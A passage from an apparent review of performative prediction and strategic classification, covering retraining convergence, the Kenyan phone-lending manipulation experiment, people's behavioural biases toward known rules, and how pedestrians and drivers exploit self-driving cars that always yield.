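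The condition ε < γ/β guarantees that retraining will settle even in the worst case, but many systems that break it may still settle. Perdomo and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 18,357 real credit records, in which applicants could alter three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. A slower method, which adjusts the model by one small step each round, also settled for small values of ε, although none of the values they tried met the theorem's condition for that method. But the applicants' reactions came from a formula, so the simulation cannot show how large ε is for real borrowers.

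### Making retraining settle

Designers can raise γ, and so make convergence more likely, by adding a penalty for large values of θ. In the version with 1.2, adding θ²/4 to the loss during retraining makes the margin settle at 33.3 cm, where people step 50 cm over the line. The designer's loss without the penalty term is then 239, far worse than with no margin. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty strong enough to guarantee convergence can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

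A well-chosen penalty can do better. According to *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025), the best penalty grows in proportion to how strongly people react, and it reduces the loss their reaction causes. For the original robot, a penalty of θ²/16 makes retraining settle at exactly 16 cm, the optimum. But to choose that penalty, the designer must already know how strongly people react.

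Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once εβ/γ exceeds 1, finding a stable model by any method can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which no efficient method is known. This holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the model. The difficulty comes from having many parameters, since the robot's equation can be solved by hand.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the designer deploy a mixture, which means picking a model at random from those produced in earlier rounds. They use "no regret" learning methods, whose average loss comes to match that of the best single model in hindsight. If the loss is bounded, the mixture is stable on average however people react, even if their behaviour jumps at a cutoff. Retraining on all past data is one such method when the loss is strongly convex. In the example where retraining alternated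 between 1 and 0, using all past data brings the model close to ½, which is also the optimum. That match is lucky, because stability does not guarantee a low loss, as Farina and Perdomo acknowledge.

### Finding the optimum

To find the best margin, a designer has to learn how people react to margins. Records from before the robot arrived show only that people step 10 cm over the line when there is no margin. In one trial, a margin of 10 cm produces an intrusion of 15 cm. If the relationship is a straight line, its slope must be 0.5, and the designer can calculate the best margin without trying any others.

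The estimate need not be exact. A designer who knows the starting point of 10 cm and estimates the slope anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 will choose a margin with a lower loss than the stable one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a consistent result by Licong Lin and Tijana Zrnic, who found that when data are scarce, a somewhat wrong model of how people react can lead to better choices than a search that assumes almost nothing. The error from the wrong model never disappears, but it may be smaller than the error from having too few trials.

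Each trial exposes people to a rule that may turn out badly, and its participants may differ from those who come later. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies this second problem and finds a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In its worst case, existing users act to make the predictions come true while the wider population acts to make them false, so the model looks accurate when its designers check it against existing users.

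The basic theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever designers deploy it. But people's behaviour changes while they are still learning how a system works, as the repeated guessing games showed. D(θ) also does not record why behaviour changed, so people who step over the line out of habit look the same in it as people who do so because they expect the robot to give way. To tell them apart, a designer needs a model of the individual, including how many steps ahead that person is thinking.

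### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new model θ into two parts, using the data that the current model φ produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part is the new model's loss under current conditions, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The second is the change in loss that comes from moving people to new behaviour, which is called steering. Suppose the robot's margin is 20 and the designer cuts it to 16. If people kept stepping 20 cm over the line, the loss would rise from 40 to 48. But they step back to 18 cm, which lowers the loss by 10, to 38, so the whole improvement over the original 40 comes from steering.

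A serious objection to treating the optimum as the goal is that the robot's loss measures what matters to the designer. People may be stepping over the line because the walkway is too narrow, and the "optimal" system pushes them back by leaving them less room. The same mathematics would let a shop steer its customers towards whatever earns it the most.

Even when the designer wants only accuracy, steering the outcome can lower the loss. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose odds depend partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin has a 70% chance of heads when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.1 points. The stable forecast is 72.2%, which exactly matches the resulting chance of heads. The optimal forecast is 75%, although heads then comes up only 72.5% of the time. The exaggeration makes heads slightly more certain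 and so easier to predict, which reduces the loss by more than the forecast's error adds to it.

However, a stable system also influences people. With no margin, people stepped 10 cm over the line, and by the time retraining settled they stepped 20 cm over. Nobody chose that result, and it put the people in the lane in more danger. A designer cannot remove the system's influence by refusing to count it. The better safeguard is to decide openly which changes in behaviour are acceptable, and to include harm to the people affected when judging a rule.

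How much a designer can steer people depends on its power. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe performative power, a measure of how far, on average, a firm could shift people's data by changing its algorithm. In a simple model, a monopoly has the most power, while two firms with interchangeable services have none. The idea is relevant to competition law. The General Court of the European Union found that Google had favoured its own shopping-comparison service in its search results, and the US Federal Trade Commission has alleged that Amazon "deliberately steers shoppers" away from some offers.

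The review also gives a rough estimate that Google could influence about 30% of a site's traffic in such a case. The estimate starts from online experiments in which moving the top search result down cut its traffic by as much as 66%. It then assumes that 80% of the site's search visitors came from Google and that 70% of those arrived while the site was in the top two results. It also lowers the 66% by an assumed fifth, because demotion probably reduces traffic less when a site starts in second place.

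### Several learners at once

Most people deal with more than one system, so each system's data depend on the others. Suppose two companies run robots in the same warehouse, and people who get used to one company's margin also become bolder with the other's. For each company, the intrusion is now 10 + 0.5 times its own margin + 0.6 times the other company's. If only one company operated there, its margin would settle at 20 cm. When both start at 0 and retrain together, their margins go to 10, 21, 33.1 and 46.4 cm and keep growing. Sound tests of each company's robots in separate warehouses could miss this growth.

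In October 2026, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, worked out a general condition for such systems. They put the influences into a table, the reflexivity matrix Γ. Its entry Γ<sub>ij</sub> = a<sub>ij</sub>/μ<sub>i</sub> limits how far a change in learner j's model can move learner i's best model. Here a<sub>ij</sub> measures how much learner j's change shifts the slope of learner i's loss, and μ<sub>i</sub> is the curvature of that loss, which plays the part of γ. For the two companies, the matrix is

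| | Effect of company A's margin | Effect of company B's margin |
|---|---|---|
| **On company A** | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **On company B** | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Convergence depends on the spectral radius of this matrix, the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks each round as it passes between the learners. If it is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable set of models, and the total excess loss stays bounded however long the process runs. In the warehouse, the spectral radius is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. With one learner, the matrix has a single entry and the condition reduces to the earlier one.

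The pattern of influence matters as well as its strength. If company B's margin affects behaviour around company A's robots but not the other way round, the spectral radius drops to 0.5. Company B then settles at 20 cm and company A at 44 cm. An earlier condition by Adhyyan Narang and colleagues combined all the influences into one number, which hid such differences. Mahrous and Di Pietro compare the two conditions for learners with simple quadratic losses, arranged in a ring so that each affects only the next. With 100 learners, the older condition guarantees convergence only if each influence is below 0.1, while the new one requires only that each be below 1.

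Mahrous and Di Pietro also show that no such guarantee can hold in general when the spectral radius is above 1. They construct noisy systems with a spectral radius of 1 + δ in which every learner that relies on its own observations keeps losing at a steady rate for a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ. Each system could be in either of two hidden states that call for very different models, and the noise makes it impossible to tell them apart quickly. Sharing all the observations would not solve this. They designed these systems to be difficult, so a real system with a spectral radius above 1 may still be learnable.

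Farina and Perdomo reach a more hopeful conclusion for several learners. If each uses a no-regret method and its losses are bounded, the mixture of all their past models is stable on average, however strongly the learners affect one another. The mixture can be stable while the individual models keep changing, so this result is compatible with that of Mahrous and Di Pietro, whose below-1 condition guarantees that the latest models themselves settle. Their guarantee is more useful for a safety rule that people have to rely on from day to day.

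Nobody can work out the entries of Γ from ordinary records, because each entry describes how one learner's best model would change if another learner deployed something different, and outside events can affect both at once. Companies would need to vary their rules deliberately and share the results, which competitors have little reason to do. Mahrous and Di Pietro also suggest damping, in which each learner moves only part of the way to its new best model. This helps when retraining overshoots in alternating directions. In the warehouse, where every wider margin leads to a still wider one, damping would only slow the widening.

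## When people adjust their behaviour to a known decision rule

The theory of performative prediction describes how behaviour shifts when a model changes, but not why. If people know a rule and want a particular decision from it, a designer can try to predict the shift from what they would gain and give up by changing their behaviour.

Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo and colleagues set out this problem in *Strategic Classification* (2016). An institution publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on measured features, such as their savings or how they use their phones. Each person then changes those features if acceptance is worth more to them than what they give up to make the change. The institution anticipates this response when it chooses its rule, which makes it a Stackelberg leader designing at depth 1.

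### Setting a threshold

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, write the standard model of each person's choice as

maximise γf(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here x is the person's natural features, x′ is what they change them to, f(x′) is 1 if the rule accepts the person and 0 if it doesn't, γ is the value of acceptance, and c is the cost of the change.

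In an invented example, 100 loan applicants have natural scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only those who score 60 or more will repay. Applicants can inflate their scores, but faking more than 10 extra points takes more effort than a loan is worth to them. If the lender sets the threshold at 60, everyone with a natural score of 50 or more gets a loan, and a fifth of the borrowers will default. If the lender sets it at 70, only people with a natural score of 60 or more will get a loan. The lender then makes no mistakes, but good borrowers who naturally score between 60 and 70 have to inflate their scores to get a loan they deserve.

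### How far people shift

Many decisions are a matter of degree, such as how much to lend. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, study linear rules, which give a person α + βx for behaviour x. If the cost of a change grows with its square, a person whose natural behaviour is x chooses x* to maximise

α + βx* − ½c(x* − x)²

One more unit of behaviour brings in β and costs c(x* − x). The person stops where the two are equal, so x* = x + β/c. With several behaviours, β becomes a list of weights and the costs form a matrix C:

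x* = x + C<sup>−1</sup>β

The diagonal of C shows how hard each behaviour is to change, and the other entries show whether changing one behaviour makes another easier or harder to change. The intercept α has no effect on behaviour because people receive it whatever they do.

Suppose β = 1 and the population consists of two equal groups, with costs of 1 and 4. The first group shifts by 1 and the second by 0.25, an average of 0.625. Subtracting 0.625 from the intercept corrects the average payment, but the first group still gets 0.375 too much and the second 0.375 too little, because the rule treats people whose behaviour was naturally high the same as people who raised it at low cost.

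Lowering β reduces this error. If the right payment equals a person's natural behaviour, which has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to how hard it is for them to change it, then the average squared error with the best intercept is (1 − β)² + 0.141β⁴. The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences between people, and the second is the error from manipulation. The total falls from 0.141 at β = 1 to 0.096 at β = 0.84. A designer who expects manipulation should therefore usually put less weight on behaviour that is easy to change. However, Björkegren and colleagues point out that the behaviour may deserve more weight if the people who find it easiest to change also deserve a higher payment, because the change is then evidence in their favour.

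A rule designed to account for manipulation can have a far lower error than an ordinary regression once people respond to it. In one simulation, half the people could manipulate their behaviour ten times as easily as the rest. An ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.25 on the original data, which rose to about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining the regression made it alternate between two bad rules. The rule designed to account for manipulation had a much higher error on the original data, 7.3, but its error was 6.9 after people responded.

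### The Kenyan phone experiment

Björkegren and colleagues tested these ideas in Nairobi with 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan. Lenders often grant these small loans based on how applicants use their phones. Some people had learned to exploit this, including a fraudster who spent months with 30 SIM cards working out a lender's rule and then took $30,000 in a day.

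Financial regulations prevented the experimenters from making loans, so they paid people according to what an app predicted about them. The app ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls, texts and battery charges. Every Wednesday it offered each participant a new "challenge", and participants received their earnings by mobile money a week later.

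The experimenters spent the first 19 weeks measuring how people normally behaved and how easily they could change. In some weeks participants had nothing special to do. In others they earned a randomly chosen amount for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. In a few cases they lost money for the behaviour instead. By comparing the same people with and without a reward, the experimenters estimated the cost c of changing each behaviour.

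Some behaviours were much easier to manipulate than others. The estimates imply that a reward of one cent per text sent leads a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week, while one cent per outgoing call leads to only about two more calls. Incoming calls were harder to increase than outgoing ones, and complicated measures, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day, were harder still to manipulate. People also differed in their ability to manipulate their behaviour, with someone at the 90th percentile finding it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

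In the remaining eight weeks, the challenges resembled a real lending decision. One offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant was a high earner, and others rewarded people for appearing intelligent or skilled with technology. The experimenters randomly assigned each person either a standard rule, fitted to normal behaviour, or a strategy-robust rule, which allowed for how people were expected to respond to it. They also randomly chose whether to keep the rule secret or to disclose it and provide a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn.

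The standard rule for income started at about 301 cents, took off 0.395 cents for each text sent, and added 0.065 for each text received and 0.625 for each call made. The robust rule lowered the amount added for each call only slightly, to 0.542 cents, but cut the deduction for each sent text to 0.107 and dropped received texts. It also included a small deduction for evening texts, which were somewhat harder to manipulate. For the standard rule, the response formula predicts about 11 fewer texts and one more call a week. People who saw that rule sent about 17 fewer texts and made about 14 more calls than in normal weeks, but these estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change.

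The next table shows the typical error across all the challenges, measured as the gap between what people received and what their actual characteristics warranted.

| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if behaviour stayed normal | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Expected after disclosure | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Actual, rule kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

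Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Disclosing the robust rule instead gave an error of $4.13, which was 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule's $3.78 and 11% higher than the robust rule's own error when secret. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), gave the 9.3% figure as about 8%. The 23% and 9.3% increases have margins of error of about 12 and 8 percentage points, but the difference in error between the two disclosed rules is statistically significant (p = 0.021).

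Secrecy protected the standard rule fairly well in this experiment, partly because people guessed badly. When participants didn't know the rule, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction that reduced their reward. When they knew the rule, 75% were in the direction that raised their reward. But each challenge lasted only a week, and the experimenters never gave people a secret challenge on a characteristic after showing them a rule for it. A real lender's customers have longer to experiment and can share what they find, as the man with 30 SIM cards demonstrated.

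The gain from robust rules may also be smaller elsewhere. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the latest online appendix to their paper that they favoured characteristics for which the standard and robust rules differed, and that these are probably more sensitive to manipulation than most. For the income challenge alone, the two disclosed rules did not differ significantly. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence, so for those characteristics even a secret rule was barely better than paying everyone the same.

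Measuring costs this way takes months, and a quicker method may be good enough for some rules. The experimenters asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to guess how much Kenyans would change various behaviours for money. The costs implied by the guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, using the guesses gave a rule for income about four-fifths of the predicted improvement that the measured costs gave. Using the guesses did not improve the rule for intelligence.

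### When people are not perfect strategists

The experiment's model ranked the disclosed rules correctly but overestimated the damage to the standard rule, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. Expecting too much manipulation is also a mistake, and the standard model of strategic classification is especially prone to it because it assumes everyone knows the rule exactly and responds perfectly.

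If people responded perfectly, scores would cluster exactly at the threshold and leave a gap just below it, since everyone within reach would have moved up. Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for this pattern in earlier studies. US lenders commonly used a credit score of 620 as the cutoff for their best rates, yet scores in a 2003 dataset show no jump at 620. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives restaurants a reason to post fake reviews, but ratings do not cluster at the rounding points either.

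Scores on New York's high-school exit exams bunched just above the pass marks because teachers, who knew the cutoffs and could set the scores themselves, raised those of pupils who had narrowly failed. The bunching disappeared after grading reforms in 2012, although pupils still had good reason to want to pass. The standard model therefore described the teachers well but not the pupils, who could study but could not control their exact scores.

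The model's conclusions also depend on everyone adapting. In the loan example, if everyone adapts, no one is left with a score between 60 and 70, so retraining keeps the threshold at 70. If a few people never adapt, those with scores from 60 to 70 appear in the data as good borrowers whom the lender is turning away, so retraining lowers the threshold to 60. Bad borrowers then inflate their scores to 60, and retraining raises the threshold again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, in the standard model, no stable rule of the desirable kind exists if even a tiny share of people don't adapt.

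The "noisy response" model assumes that each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong idea of the rule. An applicant with a score of 62 who thinks the threshold is 66 will raise the score to 66 and be rejected if the threshold is really 68. Across a population, these errors smooth out the crowd at the threshold and the gap just below it, and stable rules exist again. The best threshold is also lower than in the standard model, and it falls further as the errors grow. The designer has to estimate both how large the errors are and how hard it is for people to change their scores, but can do this from information about individuals before deploying any rule.

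The noisy model assumes that errors average out to zero, but real errors may lean in one direction. For *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 Americans to advise a relative who was applying to college. A bar chart showed exactly how much weight an AI system gave to each part of the application, such as the résumé and the cover letter. Participants had ten hours of preparation to divide between the parts. Each of the first four hours spent on a part added 5 points to its score, each of the next four added 2.5, and each hour after that added 1.

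| Application | Participants | Found the best division |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 24 | 1 |

With two unequal parts, the best plan was eight hours on the résumé and two on the letter, but participants gave the résumé about two hours too few on average. With four unequal parts, they gave the most important one about four hours too few, and 18 of the 24 put time into a part that deserved none. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that people underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important. The study can't fully separate this bias from trouble with the arithmetic or a wish to leave nothing out, and the advice was hypothetical. But it shows that people may respond poorly to a rule even when they can see all of it.

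Poor strategists can be worse for an institution than good ones. People who misjudge a rule may stop short of the threshold, overshoot it or give up. If many of those who fall short are qualified and many of those who overshoot are not, the institution accepts the wrong people. Ebrahimi and colleagues construct cases in which a firm does worse with applicants who misjudge its rule than with perfect strategists, even though it knows about their bias and chooses the rule accordingly.

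### Defending too much or too little

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, May 2026) describes two ways in which a rule built for perfect strategists can fail. The rule may guard against manipulation that doesn't happen and so reject qualified people, which the paper calls over-defence. Under-defence occurs when some unqualified people manipulate more than a perfect strategist would, and the rule accepts them because it guards against too little manipulation.

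Their model of behaviour draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. People in the model weigh losses more heavily than gains, have only a rough idea of how close they are to acceptance, and overestimate small chances. The weight on losses alone produces over-defence in the loan example. If applicants feel each point of effort as 2.25 times what it really is, Lv and colleagues' default value, they will raise their scores by at most 4.4 points. A threshold of 70 then shuts out everyone who starts below 65.6, including about 14% of the good borrowers.

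Lv and colleagues compared the two kinds of rule on six datasets, on topics such as credit, diabetes and spam. The rule built for perfect strategists was 5 to 8 percentage points less accurate against people with these biases than against perfect strategists. Against the biased people, a rule built for them was 9 to 13 points more accurate than the rule built for perfect strategists. Against perfect strategists, it ranged from 3 points worse to 1 point better. However, the biased people were simulated, using the same psychological theory as the rule built for them. The results show what a designer could gain by knowing people's biases, but they do not show that real applicants have these biases to this degree.

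### Gaming and real improvement

So far, any change in behaviour has counted as gaming. This was reasonable in the Kenyan experiment, because making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income. In other settings, people can satisfy a rule by improving the quality it is meant to measure. For example, Ebrahimi and colleagues note that students can raise their grades by studying or by cheating. Gaming changes only the measured feature, while improvement also changes the underlying quality.

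A safety rule usually aims to improve behaviour. Suppose an insurer's phone app lowers premiums for drivers who brake hard less often. A driver can improve by leaving more room to the car in front, or game the rule by leaving the phone at home on difficult journeys. To protect their score, a driver might also hesitate to brake in an emergency, which would be worse than gaming because the rule would have created a new danger.

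The response formula shows how a designer might favour improvement over gaming. Suppose the app rewards each point of score with β = 1, and the cost c is 1 for gaming and 4 for improving. Drivers then gain 1 point by gaming and 0.25 by improving, so only a fifth of the increase is real. Halving β halves both gains and leaves the proportion the same. If the insurer instead raises the cost of gaming to 8 by checking the phone's records against the car's mileage, drivers gain 0.125 by gaming and still gain 0.25 by improving, so two-thirds of the increase is real. Giving less weight to a feature that is easy to game, as the Kenyan robust rules did, therefore also weakens the incentive to improve if the same feature rewards improvement.

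Another approach is to use only features that cause the outcome, so that anyone who changes them really improves. Björkegren and colleagues note that manipulation can then be desirable, as when an exam leads students to learn the subject. But few features are purely causes, and even those can usually be faked with some effort. Dropping every easily manipulated feature also throws away information. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulations with their phone data, this did worse than keeping such features with adjusted weights, and in extreme cases it left nothing useful to predict from.

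A designer can't tell gaming from improvement by looking at the scores, since both raise them. An insurer that scores drivers, for example, would have to check whether drivers whose scores improved went on to have fewer accidents.

### Who pays for a stricter rule

When the lender in the loan example raises the threshold from 60 to 70 to keep out bad borrowers, much of the cost falls on good ones. Those with natural scores between 60 and 70 would have qualified without effort, and now spend 5 on average to reach the threshold. A rule's social burden is the average cost to qualified people of being accepted. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, across a broad class of models in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth, the optimal rule for perfect strategists imposes the largest social burden, because perfect strategists will spend the most to be accepted and keeping out the unqualified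 ones therefore requires the strictest rule.

The burden isn't evenly shared. Suppose raising a score by one point is twice as hard for a second group of applicants, perhaps because they have less time or less help. They can raise their scores by at most 5 points, so a threshold of 70 excludes good borrowers in this group whose true scores are between 60 and 65, while equally good borrowers in the other group get loans. Lowering the threshold to 65 would let these people in, but would also admit bad borrowers from the other group with true scores as low as 55. People who don't inflate their scores at all, out of honesty or because they don't know that others do it, are worst off.

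In Kenya, participants who saw a robust rule received $3.54 a week on average, compared with $3.96 for those who saw a standard one. Some of the difference was money people would have gained by manipulating their behaviour. The experiment's measure of error counts only how far each payment was from the right amount, so it excludes the time and airtime people spent on calls they made only to raise their payment.

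Counting what good borrowers spend to reach the threshold can change which rule is best. Suppose a loan is worth 10 to an applicant, and the lender loses 5, in the same units, on each bad loan. With 100 applicants who all respond perfectly, a threshold of 60 leads to ten bad loans, which cost the lender 50. A threshold of 70 leads to no bad loans, but good borrowers spend a total of 50 to reach it. A threshold of 65 leads to five bad loans, which cost 25, and good borrowers spend 12.5, for a total of 37.5. This is the lowest total of the three, but a lender that considers only its own losses will choose 70.

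## Machines that always give way

Designers program driverless cars to yield to people and to brake for other vehicles. A pedestrian who knows this can stop one by stepping into the road, and a driver can push ahead of it, both at almost no risk. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares the encounter to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

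### The crossing game

In an illustrative version of the game, whoever goes first gains 1 and whoever waits gets 0. If the car hits the pedestrian, the pedestrian loses 1,000 and the person in the car loses 100. Each cell of the table lists the car's score first and the pedestrian's second.

| | Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car stops** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Car drives on** | −100, −1,000 | 1, 0 |

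If one side is sure to go, the other's best response is to wait, so there is one Nash equilibrium in which the pedestrian goes first and another in which the car does. The pedestrian's choice depends on p, the chance that the car will not stop. Crossing is worth (1 − p) − 1,000p on average, so it beats waiting only if p is below 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Human drivers are sometimes drunk or distracted, which makes the risk too high for most people. According to Millard-Ball, pedestrians on most streets therefore give way even when they have the right of way.

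A car that always stops reduces p to 0, so the best response is to cross every time. The designer in effect acts as a Stackelberg leader by committing the car to waiting. Millard-Ball adds that the car must be able to see far enough and be moving slowly enough to brake in time. Where that holds, he expects cyclists to ride in the middle of the lane and driverless cars to cut in front of one another, because the other car will brake. The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016) quotes him describing the passenger's experience as "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children".

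### Why the car needs some way to deter people

If every pedestrian takes advantage of a car that always yields, the car makes no progress in a busy street. Roboticists call this extreme case the "freezing robot problem". In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) review their group's work on the problem. They note that most driverless cars treat pedestrians as obstacles to stop for or drive around, which is a depth-0 design.

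Their main model, Sequential Chicken, divides the encounter into turns. A car and a pedestrian approach the same spot at right angles, and on each turn both simultaneously choose whether to move one square or two. The model penalizes both slightly for lost time and heavily for a collision. If the pedestrian is three squares away and the car four, one turn later they will be at 2 and 3, 1 and 3, 2 and 2, or 1 and 2. The value of any position depends only on the positions that can follow it, so a computer can solve the game by working backwards from the end.

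The difficult positions are those where the car and the pedestrian are equally far from the meeting point. In the solution, each then slows down with a probability that rises as they get closer. Neither is certain to yield, so they occasionally collide. Camara and Fox argue that the car can make progress because this small risk gives pedestrians a reason to let some cars through.

The crossing game has a similar solution, a third equilibrium in which both sides are unpredictable. The car drives on in 1 encounter out of 1,001 and the pedestrian crosses in 1 out of 101, which leaves each of them indifferent between their two options. They collide about once in 101,000 encounters. A very small chance that the car will drive on is enough to keep pedestrians waiting most of the time, but the car does have to drive on occasionally.

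How small a chance of being hit is enough to deter people depends on how they weigh a collision against lost time. Camara and Fox's group tried to measure this by tracking pairs of people who walked towards each other and had to negotiate who went first. Only 11% of their moves departed from the model's best strategy, but they behaved as if avoiding a bump were worth about three seconds. The researchers thought that people felt safe in the laboratory and treated the task as a competition. Participants facing a simulated car in virtual reality would give up almost any amount of time to avoid a crash. If people feel the same way on a real street, a tiny chance of being hit would deter nearly all of them.

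Camara and Fox call it unethical to program a car to hit people occasionally, and they warn that a court might treat a resulting death as premeditated. Their alternative is a milder penalty that the car imposes more often. Suppose a blast of the horn lowers a pedestrian's payoff in the crossing game by 2. A pedestrian who still gets across first then averages 1 − 2q, where q is the chance of the horn, so it must sound more than half the time to deter crossing. The review also discusses jets of water and driving uncomfortably close to people. Even these mild penalties are legally doubtful, because engineers have almost no precedent for building systems that deliberately make things worse for members of the public.

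Millard-Ball suggests that cities could provide the deterrent instead of the car, by putting up fences and enforcing jaywalking laws more strictly. Some pedestrians may give way without one. He told The Register that he expected some people to let driverless cars through and others to assert their rights, and that the cars would still be viable in cities but slower.

### Cutting in front of Waymo cars

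Drivers can take advantage of a cautious car too, and there is more evidence about them. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (May 2026), Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou searched 25,906 recordings that the driverless-taxi company Waymo had released from its cars' sensors. Each recording lasts about nine seconds and tracks all the traffic around the Waymo car. The researchers looked for moments when a human driver changed lanes into the space just ahead of another vehicle, and measured the gap between the two.

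| | Ahead of a Waymo car | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap, at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The two-metre difference in the medians is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with how much gaps vary. Gaps under 5 metres, the most aggressive cut-ins, were rarer in front of Waymo cars, though they would be expected to be more common if drivers were bullying the cars. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo car's reliable braking prevents such gaps from lasting.

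Other parts of the analysis are weaker. The paper treats the higher speed of the drivers cutting in as a sign of exploitation, but its speed figures conflict. One puts the typical driver at 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car, while another puts the Waymo car at least as fast in 91.4% of cases. If the driver cutting in was faster, the gap was already widening, which makes a short gap less dangerous. The median lane change lasted only 0.6 seconds, barely above the search's half-second minimum, so some of these events may not be proper lane changes.

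Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that driverless cars keep an extra buffer of at least two metres. Drivers may respond to the buffer too, just as people stepped further into the lane when the warehouse robot left them more room.

### A field test and a simulator

Recordings from ordinary traffic cannot show what drivers believed about the car. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) studied this more directly in a Dutch field test, reported in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*. In a controlled setting, 18 people drove their own cars and encountered an ordinary car and one that appeared to drive itself but was secretly controlled by a person. The experimenters also gave participants positive or negative information about how automated cars behave. Drivers accepted smaller gaps when they could recognise a car as automated, and they pulled in closer in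 front of it after overtaking. This suggests that drivers responded to their beliefs about the car as well as to how it moved. But the test was controlled and had only 18 participants, so it provides limited evidence about ordinary traffic.

In June 2026, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed an experiment that varied the car's behaviour. Fifty drivers in New York used a virtual-reality simulator to cross a four-way junction with yield signs. A driverless car matched their speed so that both arrived at about the same time. One version of the car always yielded and another never did. The third, called "contingent", used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to decide whether to go. The paper's counts of who crossed first give these totals:

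| Driverless car | Human driver went first |
|---|---|
| Always yields | 151 of 199 trials (76%) |
| Contingent | 116 of 200 trials (58%) |
| Never yields | 10 of 195 trials (5%) |

When the driverless car had the right of way, drivers still went ahead of the yielding version in 54 of 75 trials, compared with 34 of 75 for the contingent one. A driver who goes ahead of a stopped car may only be accepting an offer, so these totals do not measure exploitation. Broaddus and colleagues also modelled how hard drivers pressed the accelerator or brake, based on both vehicles' movements over the previous few seconds. At a junction where neither vehicle clearly had priority, drivers accelerated earlier with the yielding car than with either of the others. They may have been reacting to what the car was doing at that moment, without learning anything about its rule.

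The contingent car went first nearly twice as often as the yielding car (42% of trials against 24%), although it would still give way. A car may therefore avoid freezing by responding to other people roughly as a human driver would, at least when the other person is also in a car and has something to lose from a collision.

### Exploitation, trust or a different way of driving

A driver who cuts in closely ahead of a self-driving car may be exploiting the fact that it will give way. Or the driver may have learned, correctly, that the car brakes reliably and that a shorter gap is safe. The car's own driving may also produce shorter gaps, regardless of what other drivers think of it. Alhuraish and colleagues accept that they cannot distinguish these explanations, partly because a Waymo car leaves more space ahead than human drivers do, which may itself encourage cut-ins.

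Differences in what drivers encounter can easily look like changes in how they behave. In a driving-simulator study, *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), people kept longer gaps on average when more of the trucks were automated. This was because they were behind trucks more often, and people keep further back from trucks. How closely they followed each type of vehicle had not changed. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) similarly warns that, because recordings of driverless cars at high speed often come from motorways, an apparent effect of the car may partly be an effect of the road.

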